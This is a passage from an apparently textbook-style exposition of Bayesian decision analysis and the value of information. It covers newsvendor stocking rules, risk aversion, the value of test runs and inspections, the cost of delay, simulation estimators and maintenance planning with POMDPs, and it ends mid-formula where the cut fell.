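The beam's payoff jumps at a single point. In many other problems the cost grows steadily on both sides of the right answer, but faster on one side. Raiffa and Schlaifer's example is a retailer whose product spoils at the end of the day. Each unsold unit loses the retailer $k_o$, and each unit short of demand loses a profit of $k_u$. If demand $d$ has density $f$ and cumulative probability $F$, the expected cost of stocking $q$ units is

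$$L(q)=k_o\int_{-\infty}^{q}(q-d)f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d+k_u\int_{q}^{\infty}(d-q)f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d.$$

Its derivative is $k_oF(q)-k_u[1-F(q)]$. One more unit goes unsold with probability $F(q)$, which costs $k_o$, and sells with probability $1-F(q)$, which saves $k_u$. The retailer should add units until the two effects balance:

$$F(q^*)=\frac{k_u}{k_u+k_o}.$$

The best stock is therefore a quantile of the demand distribution, and the ratio of the costs determines which one. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) still builds on this rule, which it calls well known. For normal demand with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best stock is $m+z\sigma$, where $z$ is the standard normal quantile for the cost ratio. With a mean demand of 100:

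| Cost ratio | Best stock, standard deviation 40 | Best stock, standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 134 | 117 |
| 0.9 | 151 | 126 |

If better forecasts halve the standard deviation of predicted demand, the order at a ratio of 0.9 falls from 151 to 126, even though expected demand is unchanged. If unsold units cost more than missed sales, the order rises instead. The standard deviation has no effect on the order only when the ratio is 0.5.

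With $k_o=1$ and $k_u=9$, the expected cost of ordering 151 is 70 a day at the wider spread. After the forecasts improve, ordering 126 has an expected cost of 35 a day. A retailer who kept ordering 151 because the demand estimate had not changed would expect to pay 52 a day.

Some sales records may reduce the uncertainty less than others, because a shop that sells out does not see how much more it could have sold. *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) models this with a gamma distribution for the demand parameter. Every day's sales change the distribution's second parameter, but only a day with stock left over adds 1 to the first, α. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution, relative to its mean, is $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so a sold-out day changes the retailer's estimate without reducing the uncertainty relative to that estimate.

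The rule also applies outside retail. Keller and colleagues give the example of dam design, where the year's highest water level corresponds to demand and the dam's height to stock. The best height is a quantile of the predicted water level, so a designer who learns more about the river but still expects the same peak should build lower.

The extra capacity need not shrink in proportion to the standard deviation. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) discusses a cost function in which the cost of a shortfall grows exponentially with its size. If γ sets the rate of that growth and demand is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best capacity is $m+\gamma\sigma^2/2$. With a mean of 100 and γ at 0.04, halving the standard deviation from 40 to 20 lowers the best capacity from 132 to 108, which cuts the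 extra capacity by three quarters, from 32 to 8.

### Estimation as a stocking problem

Raiffa and Schlaifer treat estimating an unknown quantity as the same problem as stocking a shop. The ideal stock equals demand, and the ideal estimate equals the true value. If an estimate costs $k_o$ per unit when it is too high and $k_u$ per unit when it is too low, the stock rule gives the best estimate. When the two costs are equal, that estimate is the median. Keller and colleagues use the 95th percentile for costs of 19 to 1, which is the stock rule with a ratio of 0.95.

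The cost of an error in an estimate depends on the action someone bases on it. Suppose the retailer knows that mean demand is 100 but thinks the standard deviation is equally likely to be 20 or 40. At a ratio of 0.9 the best order is 138, which is what a retailer who was sure of a standard deviation of 30 would order. At a ratio of 0.99 the best order is 182, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 35. The best estimate of the standard deviation therefore depends on the ratio, even when the retailer's beliefs stay the same. Raiffa and Schlaifer conclude that it is "flatly impossible" to find one estimator that is good for every use. They recommend reporting the whole posterior distribution so each user can work out the estimate they need. If the posterior is narrow enough, any reasonable estimate leads to nearly the same result.

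Keller and colleagues illustrate the effect on a decision with an imaginary dyke. They simulate 30 years of peak river flows and estimate the yearly probability of a flood, which is really 0.013. An estimate above 0.01 leads to a higher dyke, and one between 0.001 and 0.01 only to a ban on building in the valley:

| Method | Estimated flood probability | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely parameter values, taken as exact | 0.004 | Ban building |
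| Posterior mean of the logarithm | 0.006 | Ban building |
| Posterior mean | 0.009 | Ban building |
| 90th percentile of the posterior | 0.017 | Raise the dyke |

The 90th percentile is the best estimate if underestimating the order of magnitude is nine times as costly as overestimating it. However, this example uses a single simulated data set, and an engineer whose method leans towards high estimates will also raise some dykes needlessly. The threshold of 0.01 does not come from the costs either. An engineer who knows the costs needs only the posterior mean, as with the beam. Suppose that a flood would cost 200 times as much as raising the dyke, and that only one year matters. Raising the dyke is then worthwhile if the probability of a flood is above 0.005. The posterior mean of 0.009 is above this threshold, but the estimate of 0.004, which ignores the uncertainty about the parameters,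 is below it.

### Aversion to risk

Raiffa and Schlaifer's retailer and Friedli and colleagues' engineer both judge a choice by its average gain or loss in money. A small firm might not if a large loss could put it out of business. Analysts often describe such a firm with an exponential utility function, $1-e^{-w/R}$, where $w$ is the gain and $R$ is the firm's risk tolerance. A firm with a risk tolerance of €50,000 would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a bet with even chances of winning €50,000 and losing €25,000.

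In this context, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision maker values as highly as the gamble, which is a different meaning from Raiffa and Schlaifer's. For exponential utility it is $-R\ln \text{E}(e^{-\theta/R})$. If θ is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expectation is $e^{-m/R+\sigma^2/(2R^2)}$, so

$$\text{certainty equivalent}=m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2R}.$$

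This is Straub and colleagues' formula for the best capacity with $\gamma=1/R$ and the sign reversed, so the cautious investor subtracts a margin proportional to the variance instead of adding one as the designer does.

Refusing the new process pays 0 for certain, so a firm with a risk tolerance of 50 should adopt it only if the certainty equivalent is above 0:

| Average of the runs | Mean of θ | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent | Best action |
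|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runs yet | 20 | 50 | −5 | Refuse |
| 20 | 20 | 35.4 | 7.5 | Adopt |
| 10 | 15 | 35.4 | 2.5 | Adopt |
| 0 | 10 | 35.4 | −2.5 | Refuse |

A risk-neutral firm adopts the process before the runs and abandons it only if the runs average less than −20. The cautious firm rejects the process before the runs but adopts it if they average more than 5, which has a probability of 0.58. As with the beam, somewhat disappointing results can still favour the riskier action.

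The reversal depends on the risk tolerance, which firms may find hard to state. A firm with a tolerance above 62.5 would adopt on the prior alone, while one with a tolerance below 31 would still refuse after runs that average 20.

Risk aversion also lowers the failure probability that an owner should accept. If the beam's owner has a risk tolerance of 500, on the scale where a failure costs 1,000, the break-even probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. The owner should still leave the beam as it is after a reading of 3 but now strengthen it after a reading of 2.

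### What inherent variability leaves in place

In the beam example, the inspection can in principle remove all the uncertainty about the margin. Now suppose instead that part of the spread comes from next year's heaviest load, and that the inspection measures only the beam's strength. The prior standard deviation of the margin is still 1.5, and the measured strength is exactly what the engineer expected:

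| Standard deviation of the load | Standard deviation of the strength | Failure probability after the inspection | Failure probability after an exact measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.022 | 0.016 |

In the second row, the inspection no longer changes the action, although an exact measurement would. In the third row, strengthening is still the better choice even if an exact measurement confirms the estimate. This holds whenever the load's standard deviation is above 1.29, because the ratio of mean to standard deviation then stays below 2.33. Only a strength well above the estimate could then justify leaving the beam as it is.

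Inherent variability sets a similar limit on how far more data can reduce stock. If daily demand varies around a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the order at a ratio of 0.9 cannot fall below about 126, however much sales data the firm collects. Suppose the cautious firm's total gain also depends on energy prices, which the runs cannot predict and which add a standard deviation of 30. The certainty equivalent after runs that average 20 is then −1.5 instead of 7.5, and the firm should still refuse. If prices added a standard deviation of more than 44.7, the firm would refuse even if it knew that the average gain was 20.

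In a design example from Straub and colleagues, a flood barrier or similar system faces a maximum load with a mean of about 8.1. Each unit of capacity costs 1 million euros, and each unit by which the load exceeds the capacity costs about 30 million. The best capacity before any further study is 11.9, which leaves a safety margin of 3.8 above the mean load. If the designer learned the exact value of every parameter, and each equaled its prior mean, the best capacity would be 10.9. Learning the parameters would then remove about 1 unit of the margin, and the remaining 2.8 would protect against the randomness of the load itself.

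In a version of the problem with only three possible systems, perfect information would be worth 2.3 million euros if it covered everything, including the load, and 0.92 million if it covered only the parameters. Straub and colleagues recommend reporting the lower figure, because nobody can learn the future load in advance.

According to the review *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), few reliability analyses include both reducible uncertainty and inherent variability.

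### Unsafe reversals

When the decision depends only on the mean, an overconfident update does no harm if the mean has not moved. A risk-neutral firm that counts the same four runs twice gets too small a standard deviation, but if the runs average 20 it still correctly adopts. When the spread matters, the same mistake can reverse the action, and for the beam it does so by making the beam look safer than the data justify.

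Suppose the load has a standard deviation of 1.2, as in the second row of the table above, but the engineer assumes the inspection reduces all the uncertainty about the margin, including the part that comes from the load. After a reading that confirms the estimate, the engineer calculates a failure probability of 0.0023 and leaves the beam as it is. The correct probability is 0.018, so leaving the beam has an expected cost of 18, compared with 10 for strengthening it.

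Counting a bad reading twice can make a beam look safe. In the original example, a reading of 1.6 gives a mean margin of 2.3 and a failure probability of 0.015, so the engineer should strengthen the beam. Counting the reading twice lowers the mean to 2.07, but it also lowers the standard deviation to 0.87. The calculated failure probability is then 0.0085, and the engineer wrongly leaves the beam as it is.

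The other decisions have the same weakness:

- A retailer who believes that the standard deviation of demand is 20 when it is really 40 orders 126 instead of 151. At a ratio of 0.9, the shop sells out on 26 per cent of days instead of 10 per cent, and the expected cost is 89 a day instead of 70.
- If the runs average 10 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the cautious firm's certainty equivalent is −0.7, not the 2.5 that it would calculate for independent errors. It should refuse the process.

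The shape of the distribution also matters, because a failure probability depends on the tail, where there are few data. Suppose the engineer's posterior for the margin had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.06 but followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. The failure probability would be 0.007, three times the normal figure and much closer to the break-even point.

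Before acting on a smaller standard deviation, the engineer can check how much larger it would have to be to restore the old choice. After a reading of 3, leaving the beam is best as long as the standard deviation of the margin is below 1.29. It would exceed 1.29 if the standard deviation of the inspection's error were more than 2.5 instead of 1.5. The engineer can also include doubt about the inspection in the calculation, as the analysts of flight 447 should have done with the beacons. If, after seeing the reading, the engineer gives probability $q$ to the inspection having been worthless, the failure probability is $0.0023(1-q)+0.0228q$. Strengthening is again the better action when $q$ is above about 0.37.

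## Deciding whether to observe before acting

The firm has to decide whether the test runs of the new process are worth their cost before it knows what they will show. It can compare that cost with the expected value of sample information, which is the expected gain from seeing the results before choosing. In the notation of the three formulas, this gain is $V_1 - V_0$.

### Why free information cannot hurt

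The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that a free observation cannot lower the expected payoff. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains it. Define

$$g(a,z)=\sum_\theta u(a,\theta)\,p(z\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

By Bayes' theorem, this is the expected payoff of action $a$ after result $z$, multiplied by the probability of $z$. Adding it up over all the results gives the expected payoff of $a$ under the prior, because the likelihoods $p(z\mid\theta)$ sum to one for each θ. Therefore

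$$V_1=\sum_z\max_a g(a,z),\qquad V_0=\max_a\sum_z g(a,z).$$

Let $a_0$ be the best action under the prior. For every result $z$, $\max_a g(a,z)$ is at least $g(a_0,z)$, and summing over the results gives $V_1\ge V_0$. The gain $V_1-V_0$ is positive if at least one possible result makes another action strictly better than $a_0$.

The figures for Raiffa and Schlaifer's component, with a free test, show the same thing:

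| | Leave it | Adjust it | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 51.2 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| Unfavourable result | 29.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Total | 80.8 | 82.0 | 88.1 |

The test lets the manufacturer pick the better entry in each row and get 88.1, instead of having to pick one column and getting at most 82.

Skyrms names the assumptions behind the proof:

- The observation costs nothing.
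- Making it changes neither the parameter nor the actions available afterwards. In a film that Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.
- The decision maker is certain to update by Bayes' theorem and then to choose the best action under the posterior.
- The probabilities of the parameter values do not depend on which action the decision maker takes.

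The theorem can fail if any of these is false.

Skyrms also gives a more general proof. The best attainable expected payoff is a convex function of the decision maker's beliefs, because it is the upper envelope of straight lines. Its average over the possible posteriors is therefore at least its value at the prior, which is the average of those posteriors. The proof does not depend on the kind of observation, so it also covers an inspector's hunch or an hour of hard thought. The decision maker only has to trust the process enough to adopt its resulting probabilities now if someone revealed them.

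Frank Ramsey had worked out a version of the theorem in two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. He considered actions that the decision maker can adjust by small amounts, such as the firm's budget forecast, and showed that any relevant evidence then has positive value.

The theorem does not justify collecting free information for ever. Skyrms imagines someone who is always offered more free information and can always postpone the decision. If that person accepts every offer, they never decide and so never receive the payoff.

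### The value of test runs

When two actions have payoffs that are linear in θ, the choice after the runs depends only on the posterior mean of θ, $M$. Before the runs, $M$ is uncertain. Its expected value is the prior mean, and by the law of total variance, its variance is the prior variance minus the expected posterior variance. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that the distribution of $M$ spreads out as the number of runs grows, approaching the prior distribution of θ.

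With a normal prior and normal errors, $M$ is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Refusing the process pays 0, so the firm gains $-M$ from having made the runs if $M$ is negative, and nothing otherwise. Let $z=m/s$, and write $M=m+sY$, where $Y$ is a standard normal variable. The expected gain is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-z}(-m-sy)\,\varphi(y)\,\mathrm{d}y = s\int_{z}^{\infty}(y-z)\,\varphi(y)\,\mathrm{d}y = s\,[\varphi(z)-z\,(1-\Phi(z))].$$

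The first step uses the symmetry of the normal distribution, and the second uses $\int_z^\infty y\varphi(y)\,dy = \varphi(z)$. The result is the formula for perfect information with $s$ in place of the prior standard deviation, so $z$ is the distance from the prior mean to the break-even point, divided by $s$.

For $n$ runs of the process, the variance of $M$ is $2{,}500\,n/(n+4)$. Suppose that each run costs 1, or 1,000 euros:

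| Runs | s | z | Value of the runs | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 0.69 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 0.61 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 35.4 | 0.57 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 37.3 | 0.54 | 7.0 | 2.0 |

Three runs are best. The third adds about 1.2 to the value and the fourth only 0.9, which is less than it costs.

The firm does not have to check every possible number of runs. The value of perfect information is 11.5, which rules out more than 11 runs. Raiffa and Schlaifer tighten this limit by noting that a firm should never spend more on extra sampling than the remaining expected opportunity loss. Three runs leave an expected opportunity loss of 11.5 − 5.4 = 6.1, so the firm should add at most six more, which lowers the limit to nine.

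If the runs' errors are correlated, the best number of runs falls. With a correlation of 0.5, two runs are worth 3.0 and three are worth 3.3, so the firm should make only one.

A fixed cost can rule out the runs. If the firm had to pay 3 to set up the equipment before the first run, even the best plan for testing would cost more than it was worth. The firm should then adopt the process without testing it.

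The first few observations can be almost worthless even when a larger number would be worth buying. For the firm with overconfident experts, whose prior has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25, one run is worth less than one euro because a single noisy result would almost never change its decision. Four runs are worth about 160 euros and sixteen about 1,140. At 50 euros a run, one run or four would lose money, while sixteen would gain a net 340 euros or so. An analyst who considered only small samples would wrongly conclude that testing was a waste of money.

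The best number of runs also depends on what they are used for. Suppose the firm has already committed to the process and needs the runs only to forecast θ for its budget, where an error of $e$ costs $e^2/100$. The expected cost of the best forecast is the posterior variance divided by 100, which is $100/(n+4)$. Adding the cost of the runs gives $100/(n+4)+n$, which is smallest at $n=6$. The same runs are worth more for forecasting because every result changes the forecast a little.

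To decide whether to sample, we only need to measure observations and errors on a common scale, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a scientist who would make ten more observations to reduce the squared error of an estimate by one unit. That trade-off provides the scale.

### The value of inspecting the beam

The beam's failure cost jumps at a margin of 0, so the formula for straight-line payoffs doesn't apply. Without an inspection, the engineer pays 10 to strengthen the beam. With an inspection, the engineer skips the strengthening if the reading is above 1.93, which has a probability of 0.692. Skipping it saves 10 but leaves an expected failure cost of 1.84, so the inspection is worth 0.692 × (10 − 1.84), or about 5.6.

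Perfect information would be worth about 9.8, because the engineer would strengthen the beam only if it was going to fail, which has a probability of 0.0228, and would save the 10 in every other case.

At these figures, an inspection that costs 4 is worthwhile, but its value falls sharply if part of the uncertainty comes from next year's load. If the load has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the strength one of 0.9, the inspection is worth only about 0.9, because it leads to leaving the beam alone in only about a quarter of cases, and those cases still carry considerable risk.

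### The cost of delay

Observing can also delay the payoff. Suppose that the new process would bring in its gain evenly over five years and that each test run takes a month. The firm earns nothing extra while it tests, so each run loses a sixtieth of the expected payoff, in addition to its cost of 1. Two runs are now best, with a net gain of 1.4. Five runs would leave the firm worse off than adopting the process at once.

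Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, define the cost of delay as the value results would have if they arrived immediately, minus their value when they actually arrive. They apply it to two hypothetical tests of a chemical's toxicity. Test A costs $5,000 and takes a year, while Test B costs $5 million and takes five years. Before testing, the plausible toxicity values span seven orders of magnitude, which Test A narrows to four and Test B to two.

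The chemical reaches 350 million people. A regulator wants to minimise the cost of controls plus the cost of deaths, which the model values at $8.8 million each, over 20 years and with future amounts discounted at 5 per cent a year. Controls cost up to $2.2 billion a year and take two years to introduce. Without a test, the best action is to cut exposure by 73 per cent. In millions of dollars, the tests are worth:

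| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the results came at once | 9,817 | 11,272 |
| Cost of delay | 2,859 | 13,536 |
| Value after the delay | 6,958 | −2,263 |

(The paper's text gives different figures for some of these, but only those in its results table add up.) Test B gives better information, but the regulator would do better to act without it. Even a perfect test would have a value of −$2,046 million if it took five years. This does not contradict Good's theorem, because the delay makes the test costly.

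Delay is expensive here because the regulator would otherwise impose strict controls straight away. In another scenario, the uncertainty about toxicity spans only five orders of magnitude, the best cut without a test is 24 per cent, and the cost of delay for Test B falls to $683 million. Test B then has a net value of $696 million, compared with $646 million for Test A.

Hagiwara and colleagues also rank the tests by net value per dollar. Test A ranks higher on that measure even in this scenario, at about 129,000 compared with 139 for Test B. For a single chemical, net value is the better guide, since the regulator gains $50 million more from Test B. The ratio matters when the budget is fixed and many chemicals need testing, because one Test B costs as much as a thousand of Test A. The US inventory lists more than 86,000 chemicals, and toxicologists have studied only a small fraction of them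 in detail.

The results also depend on how the regulator decides. Hagiwara and colleagues model a second regulator who ignores the cost of controls and acts only when the risk has at least a 95 per cent probability of exceeding a target. This regulator cannot act on the prior alone in any of their scenarios, so waiting for a test never makes things worse. With five orders of magnitude of uncertainty, Test B is worth $1,416 million after its cost and Test A only $168 million. Test A is so imprecise that it would lead to controls in 0.1 per cent of cases, compared with 9.6 per cent for Test B.

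In both models, the regulator imposes no controls while a test is running. A regulator who could introduce controls immediately and relax them later might avoid much of the losses from delay, which would make the slower test more attractive.

### Keeping options open in an energy park

Information is worth more to someone who can do more with it. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* estimates the value of both the information and the freedom to use it. The park it studies, based on a proposal for the Port of Rotterdam, would combine offshore wind, solar panels and energy storage to supply a 250-megawatt plant that makes hydrogen from electricity. It could also trade with the grid.

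The designer can choose among four storage technologies: lithium-ion batteries, sodium-sulphur batteries, vanadium flow batteries and compressed air. Their cost, lifetime and efficiency are uncertain. For example, the prior distribution for the cost of sodium-sulphur batteries has a mean of €175 per kilowatt-hour and a standard deviation of €37.5. Wind, sunshine and the plant's demand also vary.

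The design has two stages. The designer first picks a storage technology and approximate sizes, then builds a small demonstrator while planning continues. The demonstrator measures the technology's cost, lifetime and efficiency, each with an error a quarter as large as the prior standard deviation. The designer then fixes the final sizes. Because the demonstrator's results are unknown in advance, the analysis simulates 250 sets of them and finds the best design for each.

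Under the prior, sodium-sulphur is the cheapest choice, at an average of €124.1 million a year for the whole park. The other technologies cost between €148.1 million and €176.6 million, and a park without storage €183.7 million. The next table shows what the designer gains from the demonstrators, first with one storage technology in the park and then with two:

| Average cost, € million a year | One technology | Two technologies |
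|---|---|---|
| Initial design | 124.1 | 114.0 |
| Sizes updated after the demonstrator results | 102.0 | 87.5 |
| Sizes and storage technology both updated | 88.7 | 85.7 |

With one technology, updating the sizes saves €22.1 million a year, or 18 per cent. For instance, when sodium-sulphur turns out to be cheap and efficient, the best design sometimes has more than twice as much storage as the original.

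Being free to switch technology saves a further €13.3 million a year, or 13 per cent. The gain comes entirely from the 53 per cent of simulated cases in which sodium-sulphur is no longer the best choice. Lithium-ion replaces it in nearly all of them. Over a 20-year life the savings total €266 million. To be able to switch, the designer must also develop the other three technologies, at an estimated €20 million each, so the net gain is €206 million.

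The freedom to switch technologies is worth much less in a park with two of them. The best pairs work on different time scales. With lithium-ion and compressed air, for example, the batteries handle small, quick trades and the compressed air larger, slower ones. Switching to another pair after the demonstrators saves only €1.8 million a year, or €36 million over 20 years, so it is not worth spending €40 million to develop the remaining two technologies.

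That conclusion is a close one. The estimate of €20 million per technology is deliberately high compared with British government grants for such demonstrators, which have been about €1 million to €10 million. At €10 million each, keeping the options open would pay. On the other hand, the €36 million is an undiscounted total of 20 years of savings, which would be worth only about €22 million today if discounted at 5 per cent a year.

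The case for two technologies is stronger. Two technologies with no freedom to switch cost €87.5 million a year, which is less than the €88.7 million for one technology with complete freedom. They also need two demonstrators instead of four.

The value of updating the sizes stays large under different assumptions. It falls from €26.4 million a year if the demonstrator's error is a tenth of the prior standard deviation to €16.6 million if the error is half of it. With 2024 electricity prices, it rises to €38.2 million. Assuming the designer is averse to high costs hardly changes it, because most of the risk comes from the weather and the plant's demand, which the demonstrators do not measure.

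### Simulating observations

The energy-park calculation is an example of the standard method for problems with no formula:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Draw an observation from the likelihood for that parameter value.
3. Update the prior with this observation and find the highest expected payoff among the actions.
4. Repeat many times and average the results of step 3.
5. Subtract the best expected payoff under the prior.

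Each repetition of step 3 is a complete posterior analysis, so the analyst can often run only a hundred or so. That is too few if most observations leave the action unchanged. For the overconfident firm, four runs have only a 0.037 probability of reversing the choice. A hundred simulated results would include about four reversals, and the estimated value of 0.16 would have a standard error of 0.11. Reducing the error to a tenth of the value would take about 4,800 results.

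Friedli and colleagues compare ways to get more accurate estimates from a small number of draws. The analyst can average the lowest expected cost after each measurement and subtract that average from the expected cost under the prior, instead of averaging the savings from changing the action. The two formulas give exactly the same value when averaged over all possible measurements, but their errors differ when only a sample is used.

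They also combine the two. Let $C_0$ be the expected cost of the prior action, which the analyst already knows. Let $\bar h_1$ be the average cost of keeping that action over the simulated measurements, and $\bar h_B$ the average of the lowest costs. The estimate is

$$C_0-\bar h_B+\alpha\,(\bar h_1-C_0).$$

With enough draws, $\bar h_1$ would equal $C_0$. Any gap between them arises because the draws happened to be too favourable or unfavourable, and the last term corrects for this. Setting α to 0 gives the subtraction formula, and setting it to 1 gives the average of the savings. The best α is the covariance of the two costs divided by the variance of the cost of keeping the prior action.

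Another method, importance sampling, draws more of the measurements that matter to the decision and gives them less weight to compensate. To find them, the analyst fits a fast statistical model of the failure probability to the first 30 or so measurements.

Friedli and colleagues tried these methods on three cases:

- the earlier example of a load and a resistance, for which they know the exact answer;
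- a fatigue crack, which an inspector measures after 100,000 load cycles and which causes failure if it is longer than 50 millimetres after 800,000;
- a clay slope 5 metres high, with one measurement of the soil's strength at a depth of 2 metres.

A failure costs 1,000,000 in each case, and the owner can pay to prevent it. In the first case, averaging the savings was more accurate when prevention was expensive, and subtracting was more accurate when it was cheap. The next table shows the standard deviation of the estimates in the other two cases, over 100 repetitions with 100 measurements each:

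| Case and cost of prevention | Approximate value of measuring | Averaging the savings | Subtracting the averages | Combined formula | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack, 10,000 | 5,800 | 2,722 | 377 | 551 | 217 |
| Crack, 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,821 | 1,726 | 1,427 | 275 |
| Slope, 200,000 | 80,000 | 19,634 | 9,118 | 4,764 | 6,820 |
| Slope, 900,000 | 1,200 | 1,028 | 26,392 | 919 | 632 |

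Neither simple formula is reliable on its own. When preventing the crack costs 10,000, the lowest cost cannot exceed 10,000, so it varies little between measurements and subtraction works well. When protecting the slope costs 900,000, the owner almost always keeps the prior action, and the lowest cost varies as widely as the failure probability. The random error in the subtraction is then more than 20 times the value being estimated.

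Friedli and colleagues recommend the combined formula as a default. It always performed nearly as well as the better of the simple formulas, but when preventing the crack cost 100,000, its standard deviation was still larger than the value itself. Importance sampling helped most in that case, because only a rare, large crack changes the decision. An analyst who uses the combined formula should estimate α on one half of the draws and apply it to the other half. When Friedli and colleagues used the same draws for both steps in the 100,000 case, the average estimate was only 541.

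### Regression instead of repeated updating

Health economists often avoid the repeated posterior analyses by using regression. The expected payoff of an action after an observation is an average over the parameter values that could have produced it, and regression is a method for estimating such averages. The steps are:

1. Draw several thousand parameter values from the prior and compute the payoff of every action for each.
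2. For each parameter value, simulate one data set and reduce it to a summary, such as an average.
3. For each action, regress the payoffs on the summaries. The fitted value for a data set estimates the posterior expected payoff of that action.
4. Take the highest fitted value for each data set and average these maxima.
5. Subtract the highest average payoff.

In the process example with four runs, the payoff of adopting is θ and the summary is the average of the runs, $x$. Regressing the simulated values of θ on $x$ gives a line close to the posterior mean, $10+x/2$. The analyst gets this line without applying Bayes' theorem to any data set.

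In larger models the relationship is usually curved, so analysts use flexible regressions. If the regression is too flexible, it fits the noise in the payoffs, and picking the highest fitted value overstates the value of the study. If the summary leaves out relevant information, the study looks less valuable than it is.

The simulated data also have to be realistic. A clinical trial that measures survival ends before all the patients have died, so an analyst has to simulate survival times and cut them off at the end of the follow-up. Standard software does this quickly for simple survival curves. But health agencies often assume that a treatment's benefit fades, and the resulting curve may have no formula for turning a random number into a survival time. Vervaart, Aas and colleagues (2023), in *General-Purpose Methods for Simulating Survival Data for Expected Value of Sample Information*,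 found that solving for survival times numerically took more than 10,000 times as long as standard software, even for a simple curve.

Their solution uses the table of survival probabilities that the economic model already produces. If 85 per cent of patients are alive after the first period and 76 per cent after the second, a simulated patient dies in the first period with probability 0.15 and in the second with probability 0.09. The method sets the time of death at the middle of the period. In a second version, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1 and finds the time at which a smooth curve through the table reaches that number. In one illustration, a draw of 0.32 gives a survival time of 3.6 years. Vervaart and colleagues found that both versions agreed closely with the standard method and were far faster when the treatment's benefit faded.

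### Act now, observe first, or use the data in hand

A decision maker can choose among these as follows:

1. Update the prior with any relevant data already in hand. The posterior is now the starting point.
2. Ask which results of a further observation would change the best action, and whether the decision maker would really change it. If no result would change the action, act now.
3. Add up what the cheapest useful observation would cost, including the delay. If this is more than perfect information is worth, act now.
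4. Otherwise, calculate the value of each possible observation minus its cost, trying several sample sizes, and make the one with the highest net value. If none has a positive net value, act now.
5. When the results arrive, go back to the first step.

Suppose the firm has made four runs and can buy a fifth for 1, without delay. If the four averaged −10, the posterior mean is 5, close to the break-even point. The fifth run is worth about 2.6, so the firm should make it before deciding. If they averaged 30, the posterior mean is 25 and another run is worth only 0.07, so the firm should adopt the process now.

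## Planning repeated decisions while data arrive

The firm decides only once whether to adopt its new process, but the owner of a bridge, a machine or a railway line must decide again every year or so, usually with new data. The posterior distribution after one inspection becomes the prior for the next, once the owner has allowed for any wear or repair in between. Baradel, Bouchard and Dang (2017), in *Optimal control under uncertainty and Bayesian parameters adjustments*, apply this to automated trading. They treat the trader's current distribution as part of the state of the system, and point out that the final distribution from one problem can be the prior for another.

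With repeated decisions, the best current action depends on which data will arrive later and how the owner will respond to them. The owner therefore has to optimise a whole strategy instead of a single action.

### A two-year repair

A part is damaged with probability 0.2. Damage costs 30 in each year that the owner leaves it unrepaired. A repair costs 10 and lasts, and a sound part stays sound. If no inspection is coming, the owner has three plans:

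| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Repair now | 10 |
| Repair after one year | 0.2 × 30 + 10 = 16 |
| Never repair | 0.2 × 60 = 12 |

Repairing now is best if no inspection is coming. If a free and exact inspection will take place after year one, it is better to wait and repair only if the inspection finds damage. Waiting then costs 40 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, or 8 on average, which is 2 less than repairing now. The inspection is therefore worth 2, and the prospect of it changes the best first action from repairing to waiting before the owner has observed anything. An analyst who took the immediate repair as given would wrongly conclude that the inspection was worthless, since a repaired part does not need one.

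*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar example with two moves, each up or down. Moving down first earns 20 whatever the second move is. Moving up first leads to one of two positions with equal probability. The second move then earns 30 if it is the right one for that position and nothing otherwise, and the right move differs between the two positions. Someone who has to fix both moves in advance should start with down, because starting with up earns only 15 on average. Someone who will see the position before the second move should start with up and earn 30.

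The way to find the best strategy is to work backwards from the last decision. Let $W_n(p)$ be the lowest expected cost with $n$ years left when the probability of damage is $p$. Then

$$W_1(p)=\min(10,\,30p),\qquad W_2(p)=\min\Big(10,\;30p+\sum_z p(z)\,W_1(p_z)\Big),$$

where $p_z$ is the probability of damage after inspection result $z$. In the last year, the owner should repair if $p$ is above 1/3. In the first year, with an exact inspection to come, waiting costs $30p+10p$, so repairing is best only if $p$ is above 1/4. With no inspection to come, it is best above 1/6. The coming inspection therefore changes the first action only if $p$ is between 1/6 and 1/4.

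If the inspection finds existing damage with probability $d$ and never raises a false alarm, waiting costs 6 for the first year, $2d$ for repairs and $6(1-d)$ for damage that the inspection misses. The total is $12-4d$, so waiting is better than repairing now only if the inspection finds more than half of all damage.

### Partially observable Markov decision processes

The general form of this calculation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a hidden state, such as the condition of the part, which changes from step to step with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The state determines the probability of each observation, and each combination of state and action has a cost.

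Let $b$ be the decision maker's belief about the state. As Arcieri, Hoelzl and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging POMDPs and Bayesian decision making for robust maintenance planning*, explain, the belief contains everything in the history of actions and observations that matters for the decision, so a strategy only has to assign an action to each belief. The lowest expected cost with $n$ steps left is

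$$W_n(b)=\min_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_z p(z\mid b,a)\,W_{n-1}(b_{a,z})\Big],$$

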